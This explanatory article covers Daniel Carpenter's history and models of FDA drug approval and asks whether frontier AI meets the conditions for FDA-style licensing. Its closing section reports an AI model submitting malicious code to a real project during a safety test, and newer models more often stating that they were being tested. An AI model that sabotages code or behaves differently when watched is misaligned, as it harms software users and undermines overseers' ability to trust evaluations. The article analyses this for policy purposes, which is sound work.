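# Daniel Carpenter on FDA Gatekeeping and Approval Regulation, and Its Use in Proposals to License AI

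## How the FDA gained the power to approve drugs: Carpenter's historical evidence

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard University, wrote the standard history of how it gained that power, *Reputation and Power* (2010). The book deals mostly with the years from the 1930s to the early 1990s. With Michael Ting and others, Carpenter also built mathematical models of how a regulator's veto affects firms. Since 2023, people who want governments to require approval of advanced AI models before release have pointed to the FDA as a precedent, and Carpenter has examined the comparison.

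Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it or continue developing it. The regulator's gatekeeping power is its ability to keep the product off the market until it consents. Most agencies lack this power. They can fine a company, seize its stock or limit its prices, but only once the product is on sale. In a draft of the book's introduction, Carpenter (2007) argues that gatekeeping power lets an agency with a modest budget strongly influence medical research, advertising and everyday practice around the world.

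A regulator with a veto can wrongly approve a product that falls below its standard, or wrongly reject or delay one that meets it. Statisticians would call the first mistake a Type I error, because it rejects the review's starting assumption, that the drug fails the standard, when that assumption is true. The second is a Type II error. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for a decade and a half, stressed in *Drug Kingpin*, his review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, that the two errors have very different consequences for the regulator. Approving a harmful drug attracts reporters and congressional investigators and can end a career, while hardly anyone notices when a good drug never reaches the market.

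The FDA now oversees a drug at several stages. Before a firm gives a new compound to people, it must send the FDA animal toxicity results, chemistry and manufacturing details, the plan for the first trial, and an assurance that an ethics board will review that plan. A commentary from INHN, a network of historians of psychiatric drugs, describes the three phases of trials that follow. Phase I usually gives the drug to healthy volunteers to find a safe range of doses, phase II tests it on patients with a particular disease, and phase III gathers the main evidence on whether it works, how safe it is and how much to give. The firm then submits a formal request for approval with all the test results, and the FDA decides whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. After approval, the firm must report side effects, and the FDA can demand further trials. The Congressional Research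 Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013) traces the safety requirement to a 1938 law and the effectiveness requirement to a 1962 law.

### From seizure to veto

Congress first required a federal license for some medicines in 1902, when it passed the Biologics Control Act after children died from contaminated antitoxin and vaccine. The act required makers of these products to be licensed but did not cover ordinary drugs. The public health service administered it, rather than the FDA's forerunner.

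For ordinary drugs, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed action only after sale. The Bureau of Chemistry, the office in the Department of Agriculture that later became the FDA, could seize adulterated or mislabeled goods in interstate commerce. The agency historian Suzanne White Junod writes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the law did not forbid false claims of a cure, and that Congress responded in 1912 by forbidding them only when the seller intended to defraud. In the 1930s the FDA took action against Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made of milk sugar and horsetail. The seller produced grateful letters from customers, and officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that their writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale. Dinitrophenol, a slimming ingredient, killed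 and injured many users, but according to the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, the agency could only post warnings.

Officials had reasons to want a stronger law well before any famous catastrophe. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill in 1933, and Congress took its last vote on that bill's descendant five years and a day later, according to David Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers saw little doubt in those years that some law would pass, but the two sides fought over what it would contain. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) reports that by 1937 they had settled most of their arguments and Congress had stalled.

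That autumn the Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, the new drug against streptococcal infections. Its chemists had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a relative of antifreeze, without testing the mixture on animals or people. More than 100 people died. The FDA sent out its entire field force to collect the bottles. It acted on a legal technicality, that the label was false because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

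The agency had no laboratory fit to establish which ingredient was lethal, so it asked Eugene Geiling, a pharmacologist at the University of Chicago, for help. Geiling put his graduate students to work, including Frances Kelsey, who watched the rats. Kelsey recalled in *Autobiographical Reflections* that different groups of rats got the drug alone, the solvent (diethylene glycol) alone, the flavoring, the commercial product or a harmless liquid. In every group that received diethylene glycol, the rats' urine turned red, dwindled and stopped. She observed that testing the product on a few rats would have been enough to prevent the deaths.

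Newspapers at first played the story down as a matter of Black patients in the South, a description that Keith Whittington calls inaccurate in Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*. Then the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died, and FDA officials took the opportunity to call for federal licensing of new drugs. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 gave them much of what they wanted by requiring firms to test a drug for safety and send the FDA the results before selling it. But a firm could sell the drug without the FDA's explicit approval if the agency raised no objection within sixty days, a period it could extend to 180.

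### What the agency did with a weak statute

Firms sent in more than 1,200 submissions in the first year and 13,000 by 1962. Over those two decades, FDA reviewers began to consider effectiveness, at least in part, years before Congress put it into the law. They kept worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes off the market by classing them as unsafe, reasoning that a patient who takes a useless drug for a deadly disease goes without a useful one. In 1955 the FDA refused a cancer drug called Hepasyn for this reason. Whittington describes officials weighing each drug's benefits against its harms and insisting on clearing package inserts and brochures in advance, despite protests from opponents who said doctors should judge efficacy.

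The evidence reviewers had was often very poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that company physicians handed out samples and got letters back from doctors who had tried the drug on eight patients and found that they "all got along fine." One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group, or comparable patients who went without the drug.

Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960 as one of about a dozen medical officers, some of them half-time. A month later her supervisors assigned her the application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Europe, because it looked like an easy case for a newcomer. The FDA's short biography, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, says that she refused to approve it, but her memoir describes repeated procedural objections. The Merrell company could start selling the drug unless the reviewers objected within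 sixty days. Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, each found gaps. They told Merrell that its submission was incomplete, and did so again when it sent more material.

Kelsey first objected that the clinical reports on thalidomide were mostly testimonials. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed a painful tingling in the arms and feet after long use. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it. Kelsey reasoned that if the drug damaged adult nerves in a few months, it might also harm a fetus over nine. She had worked on quinine during the war and had found that rabbit embryos could not break it down as adults did. Merrell had data only from late pregnancy. It offered to put a warning on the label, but the application was still undecided on November 30, 1961, when the firm reported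 that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

Kelsey did not predict the deformities and admitted that they had greatly surprised her. She objected because there was no evidence that the drug was safe, and that was enough because the law put the burden of proof on the firm. Her veto was also less complete than the legend suggests. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug, telling many of them not to bother much with records, and the FDA later linked ten cases of severe limb defects to those supplies.

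Meanwhile, a reform bill was failing in Congress. It came out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings, which began with drug prices and ended up exposing the poor quality of drug trials. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article about Kelsey, the "heroine" of the FDA. Carpenter's research showed that Kefauver's own subcommittee had leaked the story to help the bill, as a former FDA employee recounts in a review of Carpenter's book for the magazine *Asterisk*. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October.

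The amendments ended approval by default. A drug now needed a positive decision from the FDA, and the firm had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Patients in trials had to give informed consent, and the agency gained the authority to withdraw approved drugs. Rules issued in 1963 extended the FDA's control to research by requiring firms to file with the agency before testing a drug on people. They also set out the three phases of trials. Congress had not defined "adequate" or "well-controlled," so specialists and, in 1970, the FDA itself supplied the definitions.

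### Reputation and its uses

Carpenter explains this history through organizational reputation, the beliefs that an agency's audiences hold about its abilities, aims and conduct. The FDA's audiences include firms, scientists, doctors, Congress, the courts and the public. He separates four aspects of a reputation: performance (whether the agency gets its decisions right), technical skill (whether it has the methods to do so), legal procedure (whether it follows accepted rules) and moral conduct (whether it cares about the people its decisions affect and is free of improper influence). The thalidomide case helped the FDA so much because it strengthened the agency's reputation in all four respects. A qualified scientist had asked proper questions under the ordinary rules, resisted a company's pressure, and turned out to be right.

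Carpenter argues that an agency gains its powers through its reputation, which also helps it use them. He distinguishes three kinds of power. The first, directive power, is the ability to order a firm to do or stop doing something. When the FDA tried in the late 1960s to remove Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn, from the market, the courts at first blocked it. The agency then wrote rules on what counted as evidence of effectiveness and denied hearings to firms that had no such evidence, and the courts upheld this approach.

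The FDA's gatekeeping power extends well beyond formally refusing drugs. In 1987 Genentech, a young biotechnology company, lost a quarter of its market value overnight because of a suggestion that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about its first major drug. Genentech's president, G. Kirk Raab, liked to compare the FDA to a soldier with a machine gun.

Carpenter also describes conceptual power, which he defines as the ability to shape a field's vocabulary and methods. His main example is the three-phase trial. Regulators and companies around the world now plan research in those terms, including in countries where the FDA has no authority. The reviewer in Asterisk adds that after 2015, China modeled much of its drug regulation on the FDA's.

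The same audiences can also force the agency to change. In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer attacked the FDA for keeping experimental drugs from dying patients. Economists had complained for years, with little effect, about "drug lag," the later arrival of new medicines in the United States than in Europe. Carpenter judges that the patients' attack on the agency's moral reputation did far more to change its behavior. The FDA widened access to unapproved drugs and began to accept fewer trials and quicker measures of benefit for some diseases.

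This history fits poorly with capture theory, the view associated with the economist George Stigler and the political scientist Marver Bernstein that regulation tends to end up serving the firms it covers. In a 2010 interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA*, Carpenter pointed out that drug companies and the American Medical Association had fiercely opposed many of the FDA's new powers. Their opposition is strong evidence against the claim that the industry asked for its own regulation, but weaker evidence against the claim that big firms later benefited from rules they had not wanted, since expensive trials can keep out smaller rivals whatever anyone intended. Carpenter grants that the fees firms have paid for reviews since 1992 made the agency look less independent.

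Carpenter also disputes the idea that disasters made the FDA. He and Gisela Sin examined the 1938 law in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), which sets out the familiar story in which a shocking event rouses the public and politicians respond with a statute. The record complicates that story, because reform bills existed before both disasters, and the FDA and its allies influenced which victims the public saw and when it heard about Kelsey. But both bills were stuck until people had been hurt, and Junod notes that the clause on review before sale passed in 1938 with relatively little discussion, right after the Elixir deaths. It seems likely that the disasters determined when the laws passed, and in 1938 perhaps the gatekeeping clause itself, while the agency's earlier work determined what was ready for Congress to pass and whom Congress trusted to run it.

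### How far the evidence reaches

Carpenter spent twelve years on the research and used more than 100 archival collections on three continents, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA*. The collections included the papers of drug companies, medical associations, research hospitals and foreign regulators. These archives are good evidence for the sequence of events and the motives behind them, including who drafted a clause, who leaked a story and what officials feared. They also help reveal cases that official counts of refusals miss, such as when a company drops a promising compound halfway through testing because it expects a refusal.

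Carpenter's historical evidence cannot show how much power the FDA would have had if it had been less admired. The United States is the world's largest drug market and had no general price controls in the period he describes, so an American regulator with a veto would have had global reach even with a mediocre reputation. Miller mentions that the Environmental Protection Agency licenses pesticides and the Department of Agriculture licenses animal vaccines. A systematic comparison with those agencies would show how much reputation adds to legal power alone. Carpenter's book has a chapter on foreign drug regulators, but it is still a study of one agency, and his models and statistical tests take a different approach to the problem.

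In *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA*, on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen admired Carpenter's book and noted that its theory allows the FDA to be too strict at some times and too loose at others. This fits the history better than a theory in which the agency errs in only one direction. But it also means reputation can explain almost any decision after the fact, unless one says beforehand which audience will matter most.

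Whittington accepts most of Carpenter's history but concludes from it that officials extended their own reach and that the research culture they enforced slows the arrival of new drugs. Carpenter answers that FDA officials usually want authority where they see a public health use for it, and that they argue among themselves about what they can credibly do. The cases of Banbar and dinitrophenol support him for the 1930s, when officials could identify dangerous products but had no power to remove them. These cases don't settle whether the later expansion of the FDA's power did more good than harm, a question the book hardly tries to judge. Cowen thought the book too dismissive of drug lag. The reviewer in Asterisk agrees, with qualifications, with two criticisms the book lists, that the FDA has delayed treatments and that it has made drug development needlessly expensive.

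Miller's objection is more serious because it offers a rival account of motive. If wrong approvals ruin regulators' careers while wrong rejections go unnoticed, self-interest alone will make regulators slow, and reputation adds nothing to the explanation. The best evidence against him is the AIDS episode, in which patients organized, delay became highly visible, and the agency acted. The imbalance between the two errors is therefore real, but it varies with whether the people harmed by a wrong rejection know who they are and can make themselves heard. People with a fatal illness can do this when a specific drug is in trials, but Miller's point still holds for patients who would have gained from a drug that no firm developed, because they can't.

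Miller also disputes Carpenter's claim that the FDA's reputation and power had both waned by 2010. He replies that Congress had spent the previous decade adding to the agency's powers, letting it dictate labels, require trials after approval and restrict how firms sell risky drugs. In roughly the same years, the share of Americans who rated the FDA's work on drug safety and effectiveness as good or excellent fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006, after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to cause heart attacks and strokes. Carpenter can say that Congress and the public are different audiences, and that formal authority is only part of power. But if an agency can gain authority because it failed, a good reputation cannot be the only way to gain it.

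## Why a veto makes firms test: the models and their statistical tests

Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, built a mathematical model that separates the effect of a veto from that of an agency's reputation. The model has one firm, one product and one regulator. The firm decides whether to submit the product based on what it predicts the regulator will do, so the regulator doesn't choose its cases.

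### The model

The product has a quality x, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly. The firm starts with private knowledge equivalent to having watched n trials, of which θ succeeded, so its best estimate of x is θ/n. x follows a Beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A "high type" firm has θ = m, and a "low type" has θ = m − 1. The firm knows its type, while the regulator knows n, m and the probability p that the firm is a high type.

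The firm can run up to two experiments, one after the other. Each costs c_e and produces a public result, either success or failure. Everyone then updates by adding the new result to the old record, so a high type that passes its first test moves from m/n to (m + 1)/(n + 1). At any stage the firm can instead drop the product or submit it at a cost of c_s. Once it submits, the regulator accepts or rejects the product, and the game ends.

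If the regulator approves, the firm receives x and the regulator receives x − k, where k is the regulator's standard. Otherwise both receive nothing, and the firm has still paid its costs. Carpenter and Ting set k high enough that neither type meets the standard without testing. A high type meets it with one success, even if it also has one failure, while a low type needs two successes.

Without the veto, this firm would sell at once without testing and earn θ/n on average. Since x is never negative, no test result would lead it to keep the product off the market, so paying for a test would be a waste. With the veto, an untested submission is sure to fail, so the firm must test or give up. Neither side values information for its own sake. The firm tests because of the veto and the gap between the two sides' standards.

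This result depends on the assumption that the firm never loses money by selling a bad product. Real firms face lawsuits and lose customers, so many would do some testing even without a veto. A safer conclusion is that a veto can make a firm test more than it otherwise would.

### A worked example

Suppose n = 5 and m = 2, so that a high type's product has an expected quality of 0.4 and a low type's 0.2. (The low type is at the limit of the range the paper allows, but the formulas still work.) One firm in five is a high type, the standard k is 0.42, a submission costs 0.2 and a test costs 0.005. The average untested product has an expected quality of 0.24, so a regulator that had to accept or reject the whole pool would reject it.

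Every firm runs the first test. High types pass 40 percent of the time and low types 20 percent. Passing raises expected quality to 0.5 for high types and 0.33 for low types. The regulator wants to accept only the high types, but it can see only that a firm has passed. If it accepted every firm that passed, all the low types that passed would submit, and average quality would be 0.39, below the standard.

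In what Carpenter and Ting call the early-submission equilibrium, the regulator accepts some of these submissions at random. It picks the acceptance rate, a, that leaves a low type indifferent between submitting now and testing again. A low type that tests again passes one time in three, and two successes guarantee approval with an expected quality of 3/7. So a must satisfy

a × 1/3 − 0.2 = 1/3 × (3/7 − 0.2) − 0.005,

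which gives a = 0.81. All the successful high types submit, and so do about 46 percent of the successful low types. That is just enough to pull the average quality of submissions down to 0.42, where the regulator is indifferent too. Low types then make up 48 percent of submissions, and the chance that a submission ends in a wrong approval is 0.81 × 0.48, or about 39 percent.

After a failed first test, high types try again, but only about 2 percent of low types do. A low type now has a one-in-six chance of passing, and a pass would leave its expected quality at 2/7. It is indifferent between testing and quitting when

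1/6 × (a × 2/7 − 0.2) − 0.005 = 0,

which gives a = 0.805. Only 6 percent of the firms that fail and then pass are low types, so the chance of a wrong approval is about 4.8 percent.

Cheaper tests move the two cases in opposite directions:

| | Test costs 0.005 | Test costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| **After one success** | | |
| Regulator accepts | 81.4% | 82.6% |
| Wrong approval | 39.1% | 39.6% |
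| Wrong rejection | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| **After a failure, then a success** | | |
| Regulator accepts | 80.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong approval | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong rejection | 18.3% | 26.2% |

The effect of cheap tests depends on what the low type would do instead of submitting. After a success, it would run another test. Cheap tests make that more attractive, so the regulator can accept more early submissions without drawing in all the low types. After a failure, the low type would quit. Cheap tests make quitting less attractive, so the regulator has to reject more often to keep low types from persisting. Carpenter and Ting assume that large, experienced firms test more cheaply. They therefore predict that, among such firms, wrong approvals rise with firm size when testing is short and fall with firm size when it is long.

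In this example, about 19 products in 100 reach the market, and a third of those are wrong approvals. The products that reach it have an average quality of about 0.42, far above the pool's 0.24. But that average barely exceeds the regulator's standard, so the regulator does little better by its own measure than if it rejected everything. The veto drives away the worst products but can't reliably separate those just below the standard from those just above it.

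The same numbers also permit a late-submission equilibrium, in which the regulator rejects anything submitted after a single test and successful firms test again. Good products then reach patients later than they could have. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

A regulator that accepts and rejects at random is hard to recognize in practice. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2017) models a regulator that commits to a rule in advance and a firm that can quit at any time. The best rule lowers the approval standard when bad results are about to make the firm quit, because the regulator prefers more testing to none. If the firm has private information, the regulator can also offer a confident firm a fast track, with a standard that starts low but jumps if early results disappoint.

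### Evidence from approved drugs

To test their predictions, Carpenter and Ting needed some later sign that the FDA had approved a drug it should have refused. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines that a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, devoted to serious changes in each drug's label. Half the drugs had no such changes, and the longest entry was 48 lines long. For a newer set of 1,071 drugs, they recorded whether each drug later left the market in at least one other highly developed country (6.1 percent did) and whether it had failed to enter five or more such markets (2.9 percent had).

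They had no direct measure of testing costs, so they used the number of drugs a firm had already taken into human trials. They then split the drugs by the firm's experience and by months of clinical development. These are the main results for the more experienced firms:

| Sign of a wrong approval | Months of development | Predicted effect of firm size | Estimate (standard error) | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
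| Label changes | Under 72 | Positive | 0.173 (0.071) | 18 |
| Label changes | Under 96 | Positive | 0.019 (0.032) | 34 |
| Label changes | Over 72 | Negative | −0.026 (0.014) | 66 |
| Label changes | Over 96 | Negative | −0.059 (0.023) | 50 |
| Foreign withdrawal | Under 120 | Positive | 0.371 (0.453) | 45 |
| Foreign withdrawal | Over 120 | Negative | −0.362 (0.179) | 205 |

The label and withdrawal estimates use different scales, so only their signs and precision are comparable. All six signs match the model, but the evidence for short development is weak because the one clear result comes from 18 drugs and nearly disappears when the sample grows to 34. The evidence for long development is better, although the estimate of −0.026 is just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level. The model predicts that size has no effect for less experienced firms, and Carpenter and Ting found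 no effect distinguishable from zero.

For drugs with long development, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of firm experience was associated with a 9-percentage-point drop in wrong approvals, measured by foreign withdrawals. That drop equals 97 percent of the sample's error rate. It is hard to believe that a moderate difference in experience nearly eliminates such errors, so the direction of this result is more credible than its size.

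Firm size is also a poor proxy for the cost of testing. Large firms may write better labels or sell in more countries, and either could affect these measures. Carpenter and Ting did not test their predictions about wrong rejections, because most drugs approved abroad are eventually approved in the United States, and nobody can list the good drugs that every country rejected.

A more basic limitation is that every drug in both samples faced the FDA's veto, so the regressions can show how errors vary under a veto but not that the veto causes firms to test. The history is better evidence for that, since firms were submitting doctors' testimonials before the law required controlled studies.

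Carpenter and Ting also examined the 1992 law that introduced review fees. They reasoned that faster reviews were worth much more to firms than the fees, so the law had in effect lowered the cost of submitting a drug. In their model, a submission is a weaker sign of quality when submitting costs less, so the regulator accepts fewer drugs and makes fewer wrong approvals. Shorter approval times were associated with fewer errors in all four of their estimates, but the link was statistically significant only for drugs that had not entered foreign markets. They acknowledged that better methods of detecting hazards before approval could also explain the link.

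### Large firms and users' confidence

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) used an earlier model to show that large firms can do well under a regulator that owes them nothing. In the model, evidence about a drug's danger accumulates gradually, with random noise. Waiting gives the regulator more information but angers patients, while approval risks damage to its reputation that a later recall can't repair. The regulator's best policy is to approve once the estimated danger falls to a threshold equal to the benefit of approving minus the value of waiting to learn more.

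The regulator already knows a firm that has submitted many drugs, so it has less to learn by waiting and approves the firm's next drug sooner. Within limits, this holds even if the firm's safety record is worse than average. The first drug for a disease is also approved faster than later and better ones, because patients with no treatment press hardest for approval. Large firms benefit from both effects because they submit more drugs and tend to be first.

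This matters for capture theory because Stigler had advised scholars to infer a regulation's purpose from who benefits. Carpenter cites a 1997 study by Mary Olson that found faster approvals for firms with more employees and more applications. Capture would produce that pattern, but so would a neutral regulator that learns. Approval times alone therefore can't show whether the FDA is practicing favoritism.

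Testing may also help people who never deal with the regulator. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, added consumers who try one product at a time and learn from experience. The veto leads to more testing, so consumers begin with less uncertainty about each product. In the model they then switch sooner to better products, even if regulation does not raise average quality. A study that counts only avoided injuries as benefits would miss this gain.

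The argument depends on how consumers treat uncertainty. In the standard version of this problem, someone who can drop a bad product without penalty should prefer the less certain of two products with the same average, because they can keep it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. The model adds a penalty for dropping a product, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty matters to their consumers because of this penalty. They also assume that consumers see and believe the test results, and they leave out much of the cost of regulation. They proposed testing the theory on the FDA's removal, around 1970, of drugs that were safe but had never been proved effective. If the theory is right, doctors should have prescribed the remaining drugs with more confidence.

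### When approval beats liability or withdrawal

These models compare a veto with no regulation at all, but governments can also make firms pay for harm (liability) or order bad products off the market (withdrawal). Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani's *Regulation with Experimentation* (2018) compares all three tools. In its model, a product is either good or bad, and evidence accumulates from tests before launch and from use afterwards. The firm earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch immediately and never withdraw.

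The best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm collects all of it, liability is enough, because a firm that also pays for all the harm will test, launch and withdraw exactly as a planner acting for society would.

Drugs and vaccines often benefit people who never pay the manufacturer. A firm that bears all the harm from a bad product but receives only part of the benefit from a good one will test too little and give up too early. Approval has an advantage here because it can block products without charging the firm for harm. When these outside benefits are modest, the best policy sets the approval and withdrawal standards at the planner's level and adds some liability to stop firms from testing products that are unlikely to succeed. When the outside benefits are large, the best policy drops liability and sets both standards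 below the planner's level to keep firms testing.

Liability discourages testing more than a power to withdraw products does when that power is used alone, because a firm facing only withdrawal keeps its earnings until the order comes. If tests are cheap, the power to withdraw also gives the firm a reason to gather more evidence before launch, since a product that starts with a stronger record is likely to stay on sale longer.

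American law only partly fits this scheme. In 2008 the Supreme Court shielded makers of approved medical devices from many lawsuits, but in 2009 it refused drug makers the same protection. Henry and colleagues' reasoning would give a drug with large public benefits a strong claim to that protection.

Their case for relying on liability assumes that the firm can pay for the harm and that courts will make it pay. They cite earlier work by Steven Shavell and others showing that a mix of liability and prior regulation works better when those who cause harm can escape suit. Withdrawing a product likewise helps only if harm builds up slowly enough for someone to stop it. If a product could do more damage than its maker could pay for, or do it all at once, prior approval would seem justified even without large outside benefits.

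### Deadlines and drug safety

In Carpenter's 2004 model, a regulator waits because waiting produces information, so a rule that shortens the wait should lead to worse decisions. The 1992 fee law came with such a rule, under which the FDA agreed to review 90 percent of urgent drugs within six months and, by 1997, 90 percent of the rest within twelve months, a limit that later fell to ten. Average review times dropped from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

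In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA objected at once, and Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the figures and was sending the journal a detailed letter. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the FDA's drug center, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

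Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using data from a longer period, and promised to publish the data and code. They again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts. They found a possible cause in the records of the FDA's advisory committees. The agency settles a drug's label and risk-management plans late in the review, and a deadline may cut that work short.

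Throckmorton's point remains serious. If most approvals come near the deadline, the drugs approved at other times form a small and perhaps unusual comparison group. Difficult cases also tend to use all the time available, so risky drugs could cluster at the deadline even if the deadline made no decision worse. Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching drugs with similar recorded characteristics, but matching can't account for doubts that reviewers never wrote down. Still, the clustering is good evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions.

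The deadline studies seem to conflict with Carpenter and Ting's finding that shorter approval times were associated with fewer wrong approvals, but both could be true. The fees were meant to pay for about 600 new reviewers, who may have improved the typical review even as the deadlines made rushed reviews worse.

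## Does frontier AI meet the conditions that drug approval relies on?

In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator knows what the product is, which firm made it and the result of every test. The FDA comes fairly close to knowing all this about drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked whether a regulator could know as much about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They were responding to proposals for FDA-style licensing of AI and took no position on whether approval regulation is the best policy for medicine.

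They list six conditions that make approval workable for drugs. The regulator can identify both the product and the firms that make it. Tests exist that measure the main risks. Outsiders can see whether a firm has done its testing, and firms can't easily develop or sell a product in secret. The sixth condition is that the structure of the industry, along with professions such as medicine, helps keep the other five in place. Regulation itself partly created these conditions. For example, the law defines what counts as a new drug.

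### Defining the product

Every patient who takes a drug in a trial takes the same molecule, so FDA reviewers can pool results from thousands of patients and apply them to future patients.

An AI model is much easier to change than a drug. Its developer or a customer can train it further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning), or connect it to software that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks. Either change can make the model more dangerous, so a regulator would have to decide which variants need fresh approval. It couldn't manage to review them all, but if it reviewed only the original, people would be using versions it hadn't reviewed. Variants also make it harder to learn from accidents, because an accident with one may reveal little about another.

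Deciding which products need approval is also easier for drugs, because the law can require it for every new molecule, dangerous or not. The AI proposals cover only the most advanced models, so a regulator would have to identify the risky ones before seeing any test results.

Figures from the developer Anthropic suggest that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a poor proxy for risk, though it is a common one. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's AI safety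 law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the opposite complaint from Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations. Both complaints could be right if some frontier models need less than a tenth of the compute that others do, because a high threshold would then miss capable models and a low one would catch many that pose little danger.

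OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. He meant it as a basis for limits that developers would adopt themselves, but a regulator might also use it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that developers measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters for downloadable models. Among those with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading commercial models. If it does, a fixed limit on perplexity would allow models that are more capable each year.

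### Developers, deployers and professions

Drug companies have good reasons to identify themselves, because their research is expensive and they must claim a patent to profit from it. The FDA also deals with one responsible firm, the sponsor that submits the application, even when someone else discovered the molecule.

The developers of the largest AI models are also well known, at least for now. But Carpenter and Ezell compare them with banks, about which regulators know far more. Bank regulators track hundreds of indicators for each bank every quarter, and American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Regulation would narrow this gap somewhat, because regulated firms set up compliance departments that produce records and answer questions.

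A harder problem is that the company that deploys a model often didn't build it. A deployer may add or remove safeguards, and a regulator might reasonably want to approve those choices too. But deployers usually have less money and expertise than developers, and they can't see much of the information needed for a serious test. AI also has only the beginnings of institutions like those in medicine, where licensed doctors decide who gets an approved drug and can be sued for careless decisions.

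Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval also works best when an industry has few firms, though they admit nobody has proved this. The rising cost of training frontier models helps keep the number of developers small, but more efficient algorithms make it easier for others to join them.

One incentive from the drug industry does seem to apply to frontier AI. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so even a profitable firm wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next application. Frontier developers also depend on a steady stream of new models, so a regulator that could veto the next release would have strong influence over them, provided it could tell what they were doing.

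### Harms that nobody has listed

Carpenter and Ezell identify two obstacles as the greatest. One is enforcing both rigorous testing and limits on development and release. The other, which they call perhaps the most important, is that AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk, whereas drug reviewers work with large samples and well-defined harms.

Liver damage shows the difference. Many drugs can damage the liver, and doctors know what the damage looks like, how to detect it and how often it leads to a transplant or death. A reviewer mainly needs to know how likely a particular drug is to cause it at a particular dose, which trials can estimate.

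The economist Frank Knight described a worse situation in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Frontier AI may present something worse still, deep ambiguity, in which they can't complete the list. Testers can only look for harms that somebody has thought of. This limits red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the stress tests that regulators run on financial institutions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests had not included a severe enough fall in house prices.

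Unlike a drug, an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. A regulator who had only the attack rates could not tell whether the drop reflected better training or would disappear in ordinary use.

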